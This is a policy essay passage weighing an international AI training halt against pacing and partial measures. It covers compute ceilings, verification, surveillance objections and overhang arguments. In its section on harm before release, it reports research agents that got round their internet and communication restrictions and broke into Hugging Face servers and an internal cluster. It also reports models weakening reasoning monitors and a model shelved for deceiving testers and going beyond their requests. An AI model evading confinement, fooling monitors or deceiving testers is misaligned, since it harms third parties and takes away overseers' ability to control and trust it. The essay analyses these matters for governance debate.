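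To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, and they think only hundreds are critical to frontier development. A project on that scale would be hard to hide, but they admit that a few people working on a different approach to AI, with ordinary computers, might escape notice. American nuclear law provides a precedent. Since 1946 it has treated information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment someone discovers it, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

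### Ways around the limits

Scher and colleagues count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, because a ceiling on pre-training alone would miss much of what developers now do. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP stops companies from greatly improving the models they already have.

They leave inference mostly free. In 2025 they defended this by saying that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They also warned that if a model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research through inference, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, by more invasive means. Frontier models have improved a great deal since then, so a treaty signed now might need controls on inference from the start. Those controls would make the treaty harder to verify and make companies that depend on income from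 inference less willing to accept it. Hendrycks, who would let these companies keep selling inference, would face the same difficulty.

Someone could also split a large run among small clusters. Twenty-four clusters of sixteen H100s would cost about $12 million at 2025 prices and could in principle reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The draft treaty would forbid this, because it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. But inspectors would have to find the sites, and sites this small are the hardest to find. In practice, slow connections between the sites waste some of the computation, and Scher and colleagues would ban research on distributed training so that it stays inefficient.

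Countries would have a good reason to join, because those that stayed out would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, while members could own large clusters under supervision. Scher and colleagues model much of the arrangement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most people count as a success because so few countries have the bomb. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and built nuclear weapons anyway, and North Korea withdrew and built them despite sanctions. By MIRI's reasoning, even one such failure would be too many for a halt, since a single superintelligence anywhere might kill everyone.

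### Surveillance and a ban that never ends

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected to Hendrycks's proposal on a panel with him in November 2026. As Constantin reported, Hodak said that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

The treaty would not need such extreme measures at first. Inspectors would watch data centres and chip factories, and hardly any private individual owns enough chips to come under the rules. But Hodak's objection becomes stronger with time. If methods keep improving, governments will have to watch ever smaller clusters, and if they try to prevent the improvement, they will have to watch researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, and suggest defining the powers narrowly and having several countries control them.

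They also argue that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a private company built a superintelligence and managed to control it, they say, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled power with little public oversight. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is far off would be accepting the surveillance now to avoid a danger that might never arise.

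The AI researcher Matthew Barnett worried in *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause* (2023) that a pause might become a permanent ban, and that governments could maintain one only with worldwide controls intrusive enough to risk tyranny. A forum writer, wolajacy, argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026) that a pause could become permanent for economic reasons. In wolajacy's view, AI advances quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and once they lost confidence it would be very hard to get them back. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than running a moderate risk of extinction.

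In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace finds this fear hard to understand. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it, and later generations can decide whether to start again. That is a reasonable answer to the economic argument, because a loss of investment would not remove the demand for better AI, but it is a weaker answer to Barnett, who is worried about laws. MIRI's draft has no end date, and the Council can loosen it only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force after the other wanted to lift it. Scher and colleagues regard this as protection against short-term pressure, but it would also protect a ban that was no longer needed.

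### What governments have agreed to

Scher and colleagues wrote that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could weaken it and the political will did not exist. They acknowledged that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might expose secrets. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated the warnings about AI advances and political will when they published the report in conference proceedings in July.

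MIRI's *Summary* of the draft replies that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, for instance after a near miss. MIRI does not expect governments to sign the whole treaty at once. They might begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by counting the chips in their own countries. The United States and China could then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs before negotiating limits.

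At most, the United States and China have begun to set up channels for communicating about AI. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In the same week, Donald Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and called AI development a race that America was winning, as Roll Call reported in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

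The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say what these would be, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Such a rule would govern how armies use AI, and neither side announced any limit on training.

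No government appears to have proposed a legal maximum on training compute, but members of the US Congress have come closer. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and the United States would be committed to seeking similar bans abroad. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence by what it can do and gives no FLOP figure, so the ban would be as hard to apply in advance as the one in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*.

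Other bills in Congress use different triggers. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium* sets out his earlier proposal to stop the construction of data centres, which would still let companies train in the ones they already have. A 2025 Senate bill does set a numerical threshold, 10²⁶ operations, but Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes it as the point at which federal testing becomes compulsory, and developers could go beyond it.

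Hendrycks thinks that the November midterm elections showed how strongly voters feel about AI and that politicians in Washington can now discuss a pause openly. Casar wants a compulsory American pause even without an international agreement, despite resistance, some of it from the industry. But MIRI estimates that an American pause without China would gain only about six months.

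## Whether anything short of a halt would be enough

A worldwide halt would require much more from governments than any has offered. Its advocates believe that nothing milder would work. If better security at AI companies or slower development reduced the danger enough, governments could let large training runs continue.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers store and share models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

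The trouble started during training in May and June, when OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models, which worked on their tasks as separate agents. OpenAI gave many of these agents no internet access and no way to contact one another, but they found ways around both restrictions and exchanged information on an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. However, the people who handled a related outage in early July did not realise what it meant, and the company resumed testing its models' hacking skills.

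The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that were stuck rarely gave up. They searched for answers elsewhere, pooled what they found, and from 11 July gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. Staff discovered the activity only after a security alert on 19 July.

A rule that applied only at release would have covered none of this. A halt that began early enough would have, because the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's recent large models, and almost certainly far above MIRI's ceiling. But stricter rules on internal use might also have worked. OpenAI had run the tests without the safeguards it already used for its public products. When it later tried the same kind of test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, it found that the models' tendency to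 attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favorable, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

Such protections are less certain to hold for stronger models. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing". Newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and they are getting better at manipulating what they do write. But better security is necessary with or without a halt, because somebody would still have to confine the models that companies have already trained and guard them against theft.

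In September, OpenAI showed that a company can hold back a finished model. It cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was too deceptive in tests and went beyond what testers had asked without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI probably gave up something valuable, since it had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

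This is good evidence that a limit on release can work, even against a company's commercial interest. But OpenAI could run the tests only because it had already trained the model. A shelved model can still be stolen, or used by staff, and a model that deceived more skilfully might have passed the tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that the company wanted development to be safe internally as well as after release, a standard that no release rule can enforce.

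### Whether a halt would backfire

Nora Belrose, who then led research at the nonprofit EleutherAI on how models work internally, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would make AI more dangerous. Chips and training methods would keep improving, so developers would build up an overhang, or unused capacity, that they could put into one enormous training run when the pause ended. Capabilities would then jump, with no intermediate models for anyone to learn from. Safety researchers would also have spent the pause working on outdated models, and she thought they made progress mainly by trying methods on real systems and seeing what went wrong.

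The jump could be large. Suppose that the computation available for the biggest run grows fourfold a year and that methods become three times as efficient. After a two-year pause that slowed neither, the first new run could use

4² × 3² = 144

times the effective compute of the last one before the pause. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase, and a developer that went straight to the new limit would skip three of them.

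This fear has little historical support. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, looked for other technologies that had advanced suddenly after a period of restraint and found no clear example. The web is not one, because nobody had held it back. It spread very quickly because homes and offices already had computers, and many had modems, as Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) recalls, but rapid adoption is different from a sudden rise in capability. Heninger's result is not very reassuring, though, because few industries can use several years of accumulated equipment to make a single product, as AI developers can.

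A better reply from supporters of a halt is that governments can control how it ends. A falling compute ceiling would keep capabilities level during the halt, but the chips and methods would still be there when governments lifted the ceiling. If governments instead raised it fourfold every three months, with tests at each step, developers would need about a year to use up the 144-fold overhang. Limits on chips and on research into training methods, which MIRI and PauseAI both want, would keep the overhang smaller.

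None of this would help if the halt collapsed because a major country left the treaty or a new government repealed the law. Belrose's argument is therefore much stronger against a loose or fragile pause than against a strict treaty that holds. It also applies to Hendrycks's proposal to let companies keep selling inference, because they would keep buying chips to serve customers and could switch many of those chips to training as soon as the rules allowed.

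Belrose's alternative was gradual progress, in which researchers learn from each model how to make the next one safe. That looked more plausible in 2023 than it does now. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimated that the length of software tasks that models can complete reliably was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Anthropic had already found that by the time a long safety trial finished, more powerful models were available. Developers who never pause may therefore miss many of the lessons that Belrose expected them to learn.

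Her argument about the need for real models was stronger. Pachocki wrote that concrete advances in alignment had been "very intertwined" with general progress in AI. For example, researchers could monitor models' written reasoning only once they had built models that reasoned in writing. A halt in 2023 might have delayed that technique. Yet OpenAI learned a good deal from the Hugging Face incident by studying models it had already trained, and it did some of this work while part of its training was paused. Researchers are unlikely to run out of things to learn from existing models soon.

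Those models could also do some of the research. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, researchers and AI agents separately tried to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computation. This suggests that a year's halt would now allow much more safety research than in 2023. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is the sort of failure Belrose worried about.

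Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against dangerous AI built by others. This is a serious objection to one country or company stopping alone. If a halt covered everyone, defenders would mostly face attackers using models that already exist, and the main danger would come from anyone who cheated.

### The companies' case for pacing

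Pacing means slowing frontier development in a coordinated way without stopping it. It would avoid much of what Belrose feared, since researchers would keep getting new models to study and no large overhang would build up. Companies could keep earning money from better products, so they would have less reason to resist. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies said they supported pacing.

In Anthropic's June report, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark worried mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. They wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They thought a company that stopped alone would accomplish much less and would mostly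 change who was in the lead. An agreement would have to settle what triggered a pause, what ended it and who decided, and they acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

A few days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that companies might be unable to coordinate a pause among themselves because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

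In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They requested the means to slow down but did not say when anyone should use them, and their request would not limit any training run.

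The September calls were more urgent. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until there were shared safety standards. Auditors, governments or international bodies could then make meeting those standards a condition of further development. Six days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, though progress would "still seem fast". He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic so they could check its safety practices. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, Altman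 and Elon Musk agreed with him, and Altman said OpenAI would accept similar oversight.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued. Anthropic later suspended some training and postponed its next pre-training run. These were real sacrifices, but small compared with the speed of progress. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, even a complete two-week stop leaves that length only about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been, and OpenAI's stop was partial.

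OpenAI also soon resumed releasing models. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was delaying the model because of its hacking abilities. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. Its training run was OpenAI's largest so far and used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026) contrasted Pachocki's warning with OpenAI's announcement the same day that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday.

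Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, viewed the August pause more favourably. She described pacing as laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, with no fixed length. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her view, cautioned that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would take that time.

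PauseAI expects voluntary pacing to fail because of competition, and a few weeks of restraint in 2026 do not disprove that. Compulsory pacing would not face this objection, but it would need much of the same international verification as a halt.

The July signatories asked for tools close to what MIRI calls an off switch, but MIRI differs from them over whether slowing down would be enough. In a 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher compared a halt with light regulation, an American national project, and a standoff in which rival states sabotage each other's AI projects. They judged that all three alternatives carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Slower training would still lead to superintelligence, and in MIRI's view the extra time is useful only if researchers learn how to control superintelligence before someone builds it.

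### How likely disaster would have to be

The philosopher William MacAskill objected to this all-or-nothing reasoning in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He argued that a risk that is high but well short of certain is a reason to pursue many partial measures that each reduce it. These might include better security, outside audits, alignment research and pacing. Someone who thinks disaster is almost certain without a halt has much less reason to pursue them.

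Some invented numbers show how far the choice depends on that probability. The odds of disaster are its probability divided by the probability of avoiding it, so a 90% risk means odds of 9 to 1. Five partial measures that each halve the odds would together divide them by 2⁵, or 32, which lowers them from 9 to about 0.28, a probability of 22%. Five weaker measures that each cut the odds by a fifth would leave the risk at 75%.

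| Risk with no new measures | After five strong measures | After five weak measures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 4% |
| 30% | 1% | 12% |
| 90% | 22% | 75% |
| 99% | 76% | 97% |

Suppose that a halt would leave a 10% chance of disaster, because it might collapse or end in tyranny. A halt would then be safer than strong partial measures only if the original risk were above about 78%, but safer than weak ones if the risk were above about 25%. This comparison ignores the benefits of AI that a halt would delay and the possibility that governments would never agree to one. MacAskill's argument therefore holds only if partial measures work reasonably well and the risk is short of near-certain. Karnofsky's estimate of between 10% and 90% is so wide that it could support either course.

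Yudkowsky's position is more consistent than these numbers make it look. He is nearly certain of disaster because he thinks nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and he expects milder measures to achieve very little for the same reason. Hendrycks sees the weakness of partial measures as political. He came to support a halt after companies had blocked narrower rules.

Amodei is closer to MacAskill. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. His company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. For present models, though, the evidence supports him, because OpenAI's ordinary product safeguards made a large difference in its hacking tests. Yudkowsky could accept that result and still expect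 the same safeguards to fail against a superintelligence, which might recognise and work around them.
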